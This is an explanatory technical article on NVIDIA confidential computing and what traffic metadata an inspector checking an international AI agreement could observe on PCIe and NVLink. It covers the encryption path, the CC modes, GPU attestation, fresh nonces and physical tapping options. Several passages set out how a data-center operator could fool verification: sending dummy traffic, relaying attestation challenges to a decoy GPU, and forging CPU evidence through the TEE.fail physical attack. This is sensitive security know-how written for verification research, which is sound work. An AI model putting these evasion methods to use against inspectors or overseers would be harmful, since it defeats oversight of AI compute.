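# What an inspector can still see when GPU traffic is encrypted: metadata on PCIe and NVLink under NVIDIA confidential computing

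## How confidential computing encrypts the traffic around a GPU

Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that protect data while a computer is working on it, even from the people who run the computer. Much older forms of encryption protect data on disks and network connections, but a program needs its data in readable form to use it, and on an ordinary server whoever controls the operating system can read the data at that moment. NVIDIA, whose graphics processing units (GPUs) train and run most large AI models, added confidential computing to its Hopper generation in 2023 and kept it in the next, Blackwell. Its usual customers are companies that want to run a valuable model or process private data on someone else's machines.

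Confidential computing also matters for international agreements on AI. If states agree to limit what they do with large numbers of AI chips, an inspector might visit a data center to check compliance. Encryption keeps the inspector from reading what passes in and out of a GPU, but it does not by itself hide the metadata, meaning each transfer's size, time, direction and endpoints, and the total volume over a day or a month. This metadata might be enough to check some promises, and the data center's operator might agree to disclose it even if it would never hand over a model.

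### The parts of a GPU server

An AI server usually has one or two ordinary processors (CPUs) and several GPUs. For example, in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested a server with two Intel Xeon CPUs and eight B200 GPUs. The CPUs run the operating system, fetch data and issue commands, and the GPUs do most of the arithmetic.

PCIe connects each GPU to the CPU and carries model weights, inputs, commands and results. NVLink, NVIDIA's faster link, connects the GPUs to one another, often through switch chips called NVSwitches. Developers often split a large model across several GPUs, which then have to combine partial results many times a second. They do this through operations called collectives, such as an all-reduce, which sums values held on each GPU. This traffic goes from GPU to GPU without passing through the CPU's memory.

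The host is the server's own operating system and its hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines (VMs). In a cloud data center, the cloud company controls the host, and the customer rents a VM with one or more GPUs attached. Without special protection, the host can read the VM's memory and can access the GPU's memory and control registers over PCIe.

### The confidential VM, the protected region and the keys

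NVIDIA's scheme depends on a CPU feature, called TDX on Intel chips and SEV-SNP on AMD chips, that creates a confidential VM. The CPU encrypts the VM's memory with a temporary key unique to that VM. The host still starts and stops the VM and gives it processor time, but cannot read the data inside it.

The GPU needs a different kind of protection because its arithmetic units work on unencrypted data. When an operator switches on CC mode, the setting that activates NVIDIA's protections, the GPU reserves a compute protected region of its memory. A firewall then blocks the host from reading that region over PCIe and hides most of the control registers. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, tested the firewall on an H100, a Hopper chip, by reading the chip's entire 16-megabyte register window in four-byte fields. Switching on CC mode reduced the share of fields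 that returned a non-zero value from 7.94% to 0.02%, which left 1,042 fields. NVIDIA has published no full account of what those fields contain.

Data is thus protected inside the confidential VM and the GPU's protected region, but the link between them is unsafe. To secure the traffic, the NVIDIA driver, which runs inside the VM, and the GPU's firmware agree on secret keys at startup. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange: each side sends a public value and combines the other's value with a secret of its own. Both arrive at the same number, which an eavesdropper who saw both public values cannot feasibly compute. From this master secret, the driver and the GPU derive separate session keys for different purposes. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys for the H100. Thirty-two of them belong to the copy engines, which move data in and out of GPU memory and use different keys for each direction. The keys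 last only for the session, and user programs start only after the GPU has passed attestation, a check of a signed statement of its identity, firmware and settings.

### One copy, step by step

Consider a program in the VM that loads part of a model onto the GPU.

1. The weights start in the VM's private memory. The GPU cannot fetch them there, because the CPU blocks outside devices from private memory.
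2. The driver encrypts the weights with the session key for the CPU-to-GPU direction. It writes the result to a bounce buffer, a stretch of memory that the VM shares with the rest of the machine and that the host can therefore read.
3. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the encrypted data from the bounce buffer across PCIe.
4. The copy engine checks that nobody has altered the data, decrypts it and writes the plain weights into the protected region.

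Results travel back the same way under a different key. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes this route for both generations. With a compatible CPU and the right firmware and drivers, Blackwell can also skip the bounce buffer and encrypt in hardware on the link itself.

Gu and colleagues could confirm only part of the route by experiment. The software that handles a program's ordinary data copies is closed-source, so they inferred the route for those copies from what the design requires. Asad and Grunseid later observed the encryption on a B200 by probing the decryption function inside the VM while 8.25 GiB of data came back from the GPU. They counted 17,505 calls of about 517 kilobytes each, which matches the size of the bounce buffer. An observer on the host would presumably see the data arrive in the same pieces,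 though the probe measured only from inside the VM.

Encryption also slows transfers. Asad and Grunseid found that large copies ran at about 10 gigabytes per second, because a single CPU core encrypts the data for each GPU and extra threads do not help. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) describes similar limits on Blackwell, where encrypted channels handle transfers one at a time and every crossing adds a fixed overhead.

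When the CPU submits work to the GPU, the command also crosses an encrypted control channel. Asad and Grunseid found that this raised the time per submission from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. On the H100, the encryption covers the body of many of these messages, but Gu and colleagues could still read some of the headers. Hopper's eight-GPU mode leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted, while Blackwell encrypts it.

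### Why the content disappears and the length does not

According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA uses one cipher, AES-GCM with a 256-bit key, on every path into and out of the GPU. AES-GCM uses the key and a starting value, called the initialization vector (IV), to produce a stream of bytes that looks random to anyone without the key. It combines that stream with the message one byte at a time, so each byte of plaintext becomes one byte of ciphertext. It then computes a short tag that lets the receiver detect any change to the message. *An Interface and Algorithms for Authenticated Encryption* (McGrew, 2008), an internet standard, specifies that the ciphertext, including its tag, is always 16 bytes longer than the plaintext.

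The 96-bit IV changes with every message. If it stayed the same, equal messages would produce equal ciphertexts, and an eavesdropper could spot repetitions. Anyone who saw two different messages encrypted under the same key and IV could cancel out the keystream and learn how the two plaintexts differ. The changing IV also prevents replay, in which an attacker records a valid message and sends it again later. Sender and receiver each keep their own count, so the receiver would decrypt the old message with a new IV, and the tag check would fail.

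If the VM sends the GPU 1,000 bytes of zeros, then 1,000 bytes of model weights, then the same zeros again, the link carries three 1,016-byte strings with no visible resemblance. An observer cannot tell that the first and third messages were identical, or that they contained only zeros. But encryption adds 16 bytes to each message, whatever its length, so the observer can subtract 16 and learn that each message was exactly 1,000 bytes long.

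Asad and Grunseid's 17,505 calls added up to 8.44 GiB, about 2% more than the 8.25 GiB they set out to copy. A 16-byte tag on each call would explain only about 280 kilobytes of the difference, so nearly all of it must come from something else, probably other traffic that passed through the same function. Counting bytes should therefore give an inspector a good but inexact estimate of how much data a program moved.

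AES-GCM can also authenticate data without encrypting it, deliberately leaving it readable while preventing undetected changes. McGrew gives addresses and sequence numbers as examples, since a system often has to read them to deliver the message. Such fields, together with the lengths and timing that a link needs to work, make up its routing metadata.

Hiding the size and timing of messages takes measures beyond encryption. A sender can pad every message to a standard length, or keep a constant rate by sending dummy messages when it has no data to send. Both use bandwidth, which is scarce on a path already slowed by encryption. TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that protects most web traffic, allows padding, but *Metadata Protection Considerations for TLS Present and Future* concludes that the protocol so far offers little protection against analysis of lengths and timings. The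 developers of GnuTLS, a TLS software library, warn that even padding does not completely hide the length of the data, because the time spent processing a message can reveal it.

### What NVIDIA set out to protect

A threat model lists the attacks that a system should withstand. NVIDIA's, as Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it, covers software attacks, including attacks by the host. It also covers "basic physical attacks", such as the use of an interposer, a device inserted into a PCIe or memory connection to record what passes, as well as attacks on the cryptography, replay attacks, and attempts to roll software back to an older and weaker version. Sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service are out of scope. Gu and colleagues give opening the chip package to probe the wiring or memory inside as an example of a sophisticated physical attack. Denial of service is excluded because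 whoever controls the host can always cut the power.

NVIDIA promises to keep data and code confidential from these attackers. CC mode also closes some indirect routes by disabling the GPU's performance counters, which could reveal how a program behaves, and by limiting the server's remote-management controller to basic facts about the card's health. But NVIDIA's stated goals do not include hiding how much data crosses PCIe or when. Gu and colleagues write in the slides for their talk on *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that the system "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it".

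The researchers who found these leaks regard them as a weakness. They reported them to NVIDIA's security team and recommended encrypting more of the metadata and obscuring some of the timing. An inspector could use the same leaks as evidence, so a security fix could remove a signal that a verification scheme relied on. That risk is lower for routing metadata, which the link needs to work, than for implementation leaks, which a particular driver or firmware version happens to leave open and the next may close.

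### Where the inspector stands

An inspector who reads bounce buffers or taps a PCIe connection is in roughly the same position as the untrusted host in NVIDIA's threat model. But a hostile host wants the model or the customer's data, while the inspector wants a few facts about how the operator uses the chips, preferably without being able to learn more. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat the protection of models, data and code as a condition of any workable scheme. They divide verification into checking that declared uses of computing power follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. They propose, among other measures, devices that tap the connections between chips, but expect that an operator could get around such technical measures until much more research is done.

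*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every information-carrying wire between a cluster and the outside world. The taps would record a cryptographic fingerprint of all the traffic, and an auditor could later demand the underlying data for checking in a secure facility. This would allow a much stronger check than reading metadata, but the operator would have to produce the content on request.

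Confidential computing is designed to protect a customer from a separate party that owns the machine. Under an agreement on AI, a single operator may run the host, own the confidential VM and hold the session keys. The encryption then hides nothing from the operator, who can also send any traffic it likes. Once encrypted, the 1,000 bytes of zeros in the example looked exactly like 1,000 bytes of model weights, so an operator who wanted to mislead an inspector could send zeros continuously. The operator also controls the host's software, so the inspector would have to take the figures it reports on trust.

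An inspector might first check whether a declared chip is active. PCIe traffic suggests that it is, but the amount of traffic is a poor measure of the work done. Asad and Grunseid ran a test program that imitated a language model and needed about 181 separate submissions to the GPU for each step. When they recorded the whole step in advance as a single unit, the GPU did the same work without those 181 submissions.

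It is harder to tell whether the chip is training a model or serving one, that is, using an existing model to answer users' requests. An inspector may not need to see the content to find out. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a passive power meter outside the chip can detect synchronous training, in which many chips work in step, hidden within a workload the operator has declared as serving. Communication between GPUs is another clue. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential computing slowed training on eight GPUs by 10 to 13%, compared with 1 to 3% for well-configured serving, and they attribute the entire training slowdown to encrypted collectives. But serving a model split across several GPUs also needs collectives, so heavy traffic between GPUs does not prove training.

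The inspector may also want to know how much data a chip exchanges with other chips, since an agreement could limit how many chips work together on one model. Within a server, most of that data travels over NVLink and never enters a bounce buffer in the host's memory, so an inspector with full access to that memory could still miss it.

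## Establishing which chips are present and which mode they run

A GPU's generation and the mode it runs in determine what an inspector can read from its links. A tap on NVLink would record readable data on an eight-GPU Hopper server but only ciphertext on a Blackwell server in multi-GPU CC mode. With CC mode off, the content of both PCIe and NVLink traffic is readable, so an operator who had agreed to disclose only metadata could also reveal the model. Both sides therefore have a reason to establish the mode before anyone connects an instrument.

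### The modes and what each one encrypts

| Mode | Traffic between CPU and GPU | NVLink traffic between GPUs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC off | Unencrypted | Unencrypted | Shipped; the ordinary setting |
| Single-GPU CC mode (Hopper, Blackwell) | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | None, since each confidential VM has one GPU | Shipped: Hopper from 2023, B200 by August 2025 |
| Protected PCIe mode (eight Hopper GPUs) | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Unencrypted | Shipped by August 2025 |
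| Multi-GPU CC mode (Blackwell) | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Encrypted in hardware | Shipped: in use on B200 and B300 by June 2026 |
| Developer mode, called CC-DevTools | Encrypted, as in full CC mode | As in full CC mode | Shipped; fails standard attestation |
| Blackwell with TDISP and IDE | Encrypted in hardware on the link, without bounce buffers | As in the CC mode chosen | Announced; absent from the driver notes of August 2026 |
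| Rack-scale mode (Vera Rubin NVL72) | Encrypted, over a version of NVLink instead of PCIe | Encrypted across the rack | Announced in January 2026 |

A server's hardware limits which modes it can run. CC mode needs a GPU from the Hopper generation or later and a CPU with TDX or SEV-SNP, so a server with only older A100s can only run unprotected. Protected PCIe mode is limited to air-cooled servers with eight Hopper GPUs and four NVSwitches, all assigned to one confidential VM, according to the release notes for NVIDIA's Trusted Computing Solutions (NVIDIA, 2025).

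According to the same notes, a Hopper server in single-GPU mode can run several confidential VMs, each with its own GPU, but the GPUs cannot communicate directly. The notes also list GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory directly, as incompatible with confidential computing. For GPUs in separate VMs or servers to work on one model, their data would therefore have to leave each GPU through a bounce buffer. The host can observe this traffic, although CC mode hides its content.

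Protected PCIe mode leaves NVLink unencrypted for speed, according to NVIDIA's announcement. *The Serialized Bridge* explains the security argument, which is that one customer receives the whole set of GPUs and switches, so no other customer shares the links between them. This does not protect the customer from someone with a probe on the circuit board. An operator would probably refuse to let an inspector tap NVLink in this mode unless the instrument discarded the content immediately.

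Two NVIDIA documents from August 2025 differ on how many Blackwell GPUs one confidential VM can use. The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur, which covers the design, describes up to eight with encrypted NVLink. NVIDIA's release notes, which cover the software customers could install, allow only one and call the limit temporary. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user who gave eight GPUs to a confidential VM found that NVLink did not show up. A later post reported eight B200s working with full NVLink encryption on driver 590. Asad and Grunseid measured such a server in 2026 with driver 595.71.05, and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* lists both the B200 and the B300 as supported. An inspector should therefore go by the installed driver and firmware rather than the chip's design.

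*The Serialized Bridge* describes a B300 mode in which the host divides a server's GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight and gives each group to a different confidential-computing customer. The groups share the same NVSwitches, which the host manages. An inspector would need to know the grouping to interpret traffic at a switch, but that information comes from software the operator controls.

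NVIDIA's Confidential Containers, a packaged system for running confidential workloads, is stricter. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* and the system's *Release Notes* both require the operator to put every GPU on the host into a confidential mode. If one GPU in such a server is in CC mode, the others should be too. But NVIDIA says only that a mixture is unsupported, not that it is impossible, so the inspector would still want evidence from each chip.

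Developer mode keeps the encryption and bounce buffers but restores access to the GPU's performance counters, from which an inspector could learn far more about a workload than from PCIe traffic. However, NVIDIA warns that a GPU started in this mode fails attestation, so an inspector who wanted the counters would need a separate check that allowed developer mode and still verified everything else. The operator would also have to accept weaker protection for its own work while the mode was on.

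### Whether hardware encryption has replaced the bounce buffer

TDISP and IDE would change what an inspector can see more than any other update to current chips. The TDISP protocol lets a confidential VM admit a device and give it direct access to private memory, and IDE encrypts the packets on the PCIe link. Together they remove the bounce buffer, so the host no longer has a copy of the traffic to inspect in its own memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur list the combination among Blackwell's options, but later in the same white paper they describe it as a future feature.

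The change needs support from the CPU, the GPU, the operating system and any PCIe switch between them. Intel wrote in 2025 that its Xeon 6 processors had the necessary feature, TDX Connect, and that NVIDIA planned to support the technology on Blackwell. Linux support took longer. A developers' message carried by LWN, a Linux news site, limited the goal for version 6.19 to encrypting the link, without the step that admits a device into a confidential VM. Gu and colleagues report that this first support arrived in February 2026. According to the release notes for NVIDIA's driver 590, which they also cite, Hopper and Blackwell both still used bounce buffers.

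Kardashevskiy (2026), in *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM*, a set of proposed changes to Linux for AMD processors, listed four phases: link encryption, the TDISP procedure for locking and accepting a device, direct access to private memory, and device attestation. A month later, Xu (2026), in *[PATCH v2 00/31] PCI/TSM*, proposed similar changes for Intel processors that covered only link encryption and aimed for Linux 7.1. Because link encryption comes first, a server could for a time encrypt the link and still use bounce buffers. An inspector at the cable would then see IDE packets, while one with access to the host's memory would see the same traffic in the buffer.

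Bounce buffers were still in use in the summer of 2026. Asad and Grunseid found them on their B200 server, and NVIDIA's driver notes of August 3, *Version 595.91.07(Linux)/596.86(Windows)* (2026), include a timing fix "specifically for bounce-buffer CC modes". The notes do not mention TDISP, but the wording of the fix suggests that NVIDIA has another kind of CC mode in mind. An inspector who arrives later should check the notes for the installed driver.

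### Rack-scale systems

All the shipped confidential modes in the table support at most eight GPUs, the number in a standard server. NVIDIA also sells racks in which NVLink joins 72 GPUs, and operators use these for some of their largest models. NVIDIA's list of platforms for Confidential Containers includes the H100, H200 and B200 but none of the 72-GPU Blackwell racks.

In January 2026, NVIDIA announced that the next such rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, would be its first to offer confidential computing across the whole rack, including the CPUs, the GPUs and the NVLink connections among them. NVIDIA planned for its partners to sell Rubin systems from the second half of 2026, but the list of supported server platforms in the August driver notes ends with Blackwell.

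Rubin would also move traffic between CPU and GPU off PCIe, where an inspector could watch it on current servers. In a Vera Rubin rack, each CPU connects to its GPUs through NVLink-C2C, a short link between chips on the same board. PCIe still serves the network cards and storage, so an inspector with a PCIe tap could measure what enters and leaves the machine but not what passes between CPU and GPU.

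### How a GPU proves its identity and state

Attestation is meant to let an inspector check which chips and modes are in use without relying on the operator, who might lie. NVIDIA fuses a unique private key into each GPU during manufacture and says that no software, firmware or host system ever has access to it. The GPU uses this device identity key to certify a second key, the attestation key, with which it signs reports about its current state.

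A verifier has to know that these keys belong to a real NVIDIA chip. It finds out through a chain of certificates, in which each certificate is a signed statement about the next key down. Gu and colleagues traced the procedure on an H100:

1. A verification program inside the confidential VM collects five certificates. The GPU supplies the ones for its attestation key and its device identity. The driver supplies the other three, for NVIDIA's provisioning authority, the chip model and the root of the chain.
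2. The program discards the root certificate it received and uses its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.
3. It checks the signatures along the chain and asks an NVIDIA online service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
4. It requests a report from the GPU, which signs the report with the attestation key. The GPU derives this key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, so altered firmware should produce a different key.
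5. The program reads the report's 64 measurement records. Each contains a hash, a short fingerprint, of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A separate block identifies the driver and the GPU's startup firmware, called the VBIOS.
6. It downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions, verifies the signatures on them and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

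If every check succeeds, the user can mark the GPU as ready, and it begins to accept work. In Protected PCIe mode, the checks also cover the NVSwitches.

A valid report identifies one chip, its firmware and whether it is in an approved confidential mode. It also gives the driver version, which helps the inspector determine whether the server uses bounce buffers. Every GPU has its own identity certificate, so an operator who declares 1,000 GPUs should be able to produce 1,000 different certificates, and showing the same chip twice would produce a duplicate. The count is only a minimum, because an undeclared GPU produces no report.

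A report also describes the GPU at a single moment. The GPU's board stores the mode setting in a memory chip, and a change takes effect at the next reset. An operator could pass the check, then change the setting, reset the GPU and run it unprotected. A customer usually attests a GPU once, before sending it any secrets, but an inspector would want to repeat the check without warning. A reset deletes the session keys and interrupts whatever the GPU is doing, so the operator would lose working time by switching modes around each check.

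### Who can ask for a report, and why the challenge must be fresh

NVIDIA designed attestation for the machine's operator and the customer who rents it. Nertney and Mandakolathur recommend that the host check its hardware before starting any VMs, and that the customer check again from inside the confidential VM. NVIDIA also runs a remote service that verifies the GPU's report together with the CPU's evidence, so a distant customer can wait until verification succeeds before releasing the key to an encrypted model.

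An inspector has neither of these positions by default, because the operator controls the host and may also own the VM. The inspector could ask the operator to request reports and share them, or the agreement could require the operator to run a verification program that both sides had examined. Sharing reports is simpler and need not reveal anything about the workload. The reports are signed, so the operator cannot alter them without being detected, and the inspector can check them later on a separate computer using NVIDIA's certificates and reference values.

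The operator could still substitute an old report. Suppose a GPU passes attestation on Monday and the operator saves the report. On Tuesday the operator turns CC mode off, or moves the GPU to another building, and presents Monday's report, whose signature is still valid. To prevent this, the inspector chooses a new long random number, called a nonce, for each check and requires the signed report to include it, so a report saved earlier will not match. SPDM, the standard protocol that NVIDIA's driver and GPU use to set up their secure session, has a field for a nonce in its request for signed measurements.

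This only works if the inspector chooses the number and keeps it secret until the moment of the request. If the operator's software generates it, the inspector cannot tell whether the number and report are new or were made last week. Challenging all the declared GPUs at once would also make it harder to move one chip between rooms and present it under several serial numbers, although the duplicate certificate should expose this anyway.

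### What the inspector takes on trust from NVIDIA

The whole procedure depends on NVIDIA, which creates the identity keys, issues the certificates, runs the revocation service and publishes the reference values. If NVIDIA certified a key held in ordinary software, that software could produce valid reports for GPUs that do not exist. A thief who obtained NVIDIA's signing keys could do the same. NVIDIA could also approve firmware that misreports its mode, and its measurements would still match the reference values.

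Outsiders have limited means of checking how attestation works because most of the software involved is closed. Gu and colleagues could not establish which processor inside the GPU produces the attestation report, since an NVIDIA talk names one security processor and the company's patents name another. They point out that the difference does not matter for security as long as both are trustworthy. But an inspector can verify only that NVIDIA approved the firmware, not that the firmware does what NVIDIA says.

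Trusting NVIDIA is easier for a commercial customer, who already relies on the maker of any chip it buys, than for a state in an agreement with another state. NVIDIA is an American company subject to American law, so another government might not accept its signature as sufficient evidence about chips in the United States. Independent experts could review the firmware source code and confirm that it matches the reference values, but this review would not cover the manufacture of the keys, which happens long before an inspector arrives.

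### From a genuine chip to a particular cable

If NVIDIA is honest and the report is fresh, the inspector knows that a genuine GPU was in CC mode when it signed the challenge, but not that this GPU is the one on the tapped cable. The challenge travels through the operator's software, which could forward it to a different GPU and return that GPU's answer. The GPU on the tapped cable could meanwhile be running in another mode.

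A nonce cannot prevent this because the forwarding happens live. Timing the response is little help either. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, enough for a round trip to a chip 100 kilometers away. If a GPU's signing time varies by even one millisecond, the inspector could not distinguish that chip from one in the rack.

The session keys come from the same secure session that supports attestation, so if the GPU can decrypt what the confidential VM sends, a customer inside the VM knows that the data reached the chip that holds the keys, wherever that chip is. But an inspector at the cable has no keys and sees ciphertext that could belong to any session. PCIe packets also carry a requester identifier, but it identifies a position on the bus, not a particular chip.

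The customer's own checks don't establish the hardware's location either, because none of them identifies a rack, slot or cable. *The Serialized Bridge* lists what a confidential VM on a B300 can verify: the CPU's evidence, the GPU's mode, whether the GPU is ready, and the health of the NVLink connections as far as the VM can see it.

To check that the attestation report and the observed traffic come from the same GPU, the inspector could ask the operator to have the attested GPU perform an unusual series of transfers, such as 300 megabytes, a two-second pause and then 70 megabytes, and watch for that pattern at the tap. A match would rule out simple wiring mistakes. It would be only weak evidence against deception, because an operator who had arranged a decoy could make both GPUs perform the same series.

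### TEE.fail and physical access

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, a physical attack on servers with Intel and AMD processors. It recovers the secret keys the CPU uses to sign attestation evidence, even on fully updated machines, with equipment the researchers built for under $1,000. An attacker with such a key can produce valid evidence for a confidential VM that does not exist.

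The attack undermines GPU attestation without extracting the GPU's identity key. A customer normally relies on evidence from the CPU that a genuine confidential VM checked the GPU. The researchers showed that an attacker who can forge this evidence can run an AI workload without any confidential-computing protection while the customer believes it is protected.

Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it did not plan to release a fix. NVIDIA said physical controls reduce the risk to its GPUs. NVIDIA's threat model covers probes on memory connections, but the CPU protects the VM's memory, so NVIDIA depends for that protection on Intel and AMD, which exclude the attack from their own threat models.

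The exclusion is reasonable for a cloud customer, who mainly fears a dishonest employee or a hacked host. But under an agreement on AI, the party with a motive to cheat owns the building, employs the technicians and can work on a server for months. The inspector therefore cannot rely on CPU attestation alone to prove that an approved verification program is running in a VM. The inspector can still tell from a fresh GPU report that a genuine chip signed it, because TEE.fail does not expose the GPU's own key.

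### What serial numbers, seals and inventories add

An inspector who visits in person can partly establish which chips the cables connect to. The simplest method is to attest each server in isolation. The operator disconnects the server from every network. The inspector checks that no other link leads out, then connects a trusted computer to send the challenge. Because the server can't reach another machine, a valid report must come from a GPU inside its chassis. The inspector can keep the report and check for revoked certificates later. A server with eight GPUs should produce eight different identity certificates.

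The inspector would then record which certificates belong to which serial numbers, slots and cables. A serial number on a label is weak evidence by itself because anyone can print another label. If it is paired with an identity certificate, a later inspector can challenge the same chip remotely and know where it was at the last visit. The record would also show which GPUs share an NVSwitch, which the inspector would otherwise have to learn from the host.

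Tamper-evident seals on the chassis and each cable connector help keep the record accurate between visits. They do not stop the operator from opening the chassis or disconnecting a cable, but doing so should visibly damage the seal. International inspectors already use seals on equipment and stores of nuclear material. Maintenance complicates their use in a data center, because GPUs and cables fail routinely and technicians have to replace them. The agreement would need a replacement procedure, such as keeping the failed part for inspection and attesting the new one before it enters service. The inspector would also still need to repeat the challenges, because changing the mode requires only software and a reset, which leave the seals intact.

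To check for chips that never sign an attestation report, the inspector could compare the identity certificates collected on site with sales and shipping records, if NVIDIA and the server makers agreed to provide them. If the records show 10,000 GPUs delivered to an operator and the inspector has found 9,200, the operator has to account for the other 800, whether as spares, returns or chips at another site. Smuggled chips would be missing from the operator's delivery records too, so finding them would take a physical search or evidence such as a building's power use.

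## Choosing where to measure and whose instrument to trust

An inspector can collect metadata from the server's own software, from the links inside its case or from the cables that leave it. More metadata is visible close to the GPU, but the operator owns the instruments already there, and adding new ones is hard. Farther out, the inspector can install independent equipment more easily but misses traffic that stays inside the server or rack.

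| Measuring point | What becomes visible | Who controls the instrument | Adding it to an existing server | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host memory and hypervisor | Size and timing of encrypted transfers through bounce buffers | Operator | Needs only software | Altered software gives false figures; misses NVLink; loses its source if TDISP removes the buffers |
| Management controller | In CC mode, only the health of the GPUs | Operator | Already present | Too coarse to show transfers; the operator can alter its reports |
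| PCIe analyzer or interposer | Size, timing and direction of traffic on one link | Whoever supplies and guards it | Possible, but someone has to stop and open the server | Tampering; misses NVLink and any GPU without an instrument |
| PCIe switch counters | Total traffic through each port | Operator | Present in servers with such a switch | False figures; misses NVLink |
| NVSwitch and fabric-management counters | Total NVLink traffic through each port, if CC mode leaves the counters readable | Operator, through the host or the confidential VM | Already present | False figures; an update could remove them |
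| Network card | Volume and timing of data entering and leaving the server | Operator, unless both sides agree on a replacement card | Cards are replaceable | A second card or cable; misses traffic inside the server |
| Optical link leaving the server | Volume, timing and readable addresses | Inspector can own the recorder | Needs a splitter and sometimes new transceivers | An unmonitored path; misses traffic inside the server or rack |

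### What CC mode leaves to the server's own instruments

The cheapest instrument is a program on the host that logs when each bounce buffer fills and how much data it holds. The inspector would have no good way to check that program, because attestation, as Asad and Grunseid describe it, covers the confidential VM and the GPU but not the hypervisor. An operator could run an altered hypervisor that logged false figures and still pass every attestation check.

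The management controller is a separate computer on the motherboard, with its own network connection, that technicians use to repair a server remotely. On an ordinary server it gives them almost complete access. Nertney and Mandakolathur list a virtual screen and keyboard, power control, firmware updates, and each GPU's temperature and performance counters. The health data that remains in CC mode might show the inspector that a GPU is present and working, but not how much data it moved. An operator would also have good reason to refuse the inspector a login, since the controller can still switch off the server.

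CC mode also closes JTAG, a low-level interface for debugging chips, and disables the GPU's performance counters except in developer mode.

Nertney and Mandakolathur do not list the counters that CC mode disables or discuss the counters in the NVSwitches. An inspector who wants to use a switch's byte counts would have to test whether the installed software still supplies them. In Protected PCIe mode the switches belong to the confidential VM, while on a B300 the host manages them. Under an agreement on AI, the operator may control both the VM and the host.

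### Instruments on the links inside the server

Engineers already use PCIe analyzers to debug new chips or test whether a product follows the standard. The analyzer sits between a computer and a device and records everything that crosses the connection. An inspector could use the same equipment on a GPU in CC mode without reading the content.

Installing analyzers across a data center would be much harder than using one in a laboratory. Each analyzer covers one link, so a server with eight GPUs needs eight analyzers, or fewer if several GPUs share a PCIe switch. The GPUs in these servers are usually mounted on a shared board rather than in standard slots, so an ordinary slot adapter would not fit.

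An instrument that keeps only metadata produces a manageable amount of data. At the 10 gigabytes per second that Asad and Grunseid measured for large encrypted copies, a full recording would fill a one-terabyte drive in 100 seconds. An instrument that recorded one eight-byte total every millisecond would produce about 700 megabytes a day.

An operator might worry that a device in the live connection could change the traffic as well as record it. In CC mode, the GPU and the driver check the authentication tag on each encrypted message, so a malicious interposer could delay or interrupt a transfer but could not alter the encrypted data without causing an error.

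Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest the simpler option of plugging a monitor into an unused PCIe slot. They note that trays in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks have eight slots for drives, some of which may be empty. But a device in a spare slot does not receive the traffic between the CPU and a GPU. It would have to request data from the GPU's memory, and CC mode blocks such requests from third-party devices. Petrie and Aarne warn that even without CC mode, a sophisticated operator might forge the replies, since they pass through several other components.

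Another option is to replace the management controller or the network card with a version built for verification. The network card is more promising for measuring traffic because data for other servers already passes through it. Building the monitor into the AI chip would give it better access, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development.

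NVLink is harder to tap than PCIe. Baker and colleagues judged in July 2025 that adding taps to the links of individual chips, including NVLink and the connections to GPU memory, would be "very difficult". These links carry terabytes per second, NVLink is proprietary, and the memory sits in the same package as the chip. Tapping them would require replacing or modifying some of the most advanced parts of the server.

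Later work has made the obstacles more specific without removing them. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note last updated in April 2026, describes two ways to tap copper links such as NVLink:

- **In the switch.** NVIDIA could modify the NVSwitch so that it copied a sample of the traffic to a monitoring port. This would not delay the original traffic, but it needs a new chip and NVIDIA's cooperation.
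- **In the cable.** A retimer, a chip that cleans up and resends a weakened signal, could supply a copy as it works. Current retimers add about 60 nanoseconds each, and their makers would have to add an output for the copy.

Cankaya expects either approach to be expensive and to need at least a year before manufacturing could begin. An inspector who needs NVLink metadata sooner can use only the switch's own counters, read through the operator's software.

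### Taps on the cables that leave the server

Baker and colleagues consider taps between servers less difficult. These links carry around 100 gigabytes per second, their specifications are more open, and the equipment is easier to replace. But such taps miss everything that stays inside a server. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more optimistic about coarse measurements, and rates sensors for properties such as power draw and network traffic as highly feasible within one to two years.

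Baker and colleagues want to compare the content of the traffic with the operator's declared workload, so a tap is useful to them only if the traffic is unencrypted or the operator shares the keys. An inspector who needs only the volumes and times of the traffic doesn't need either condition.

Optical fiber is the easiest link to tap. A splitter made of two fused glass fibers sends a fixed share of the light to a recorder and the rest to its destination. If it diverts 10%, the original link loses −10 log₁₀(0.9), or about 0.46 decibels, plus up to 0.3 decibels from joints and imperfections. According to Cankaya, the single-mode fiber that typically connects groups of servers can usually tolerate this loss. But some links have little light to spare, and a loss of even half a decibel across a large data center would measurably increase failures.

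Cankaya does not expect splitters to be practical on the cheaper multimode fiber that many shorter links use. The operator would first have to replace the transceivers, which convert between electrical signals and light. A full replacement would cost about 1% of the data center's total cost.

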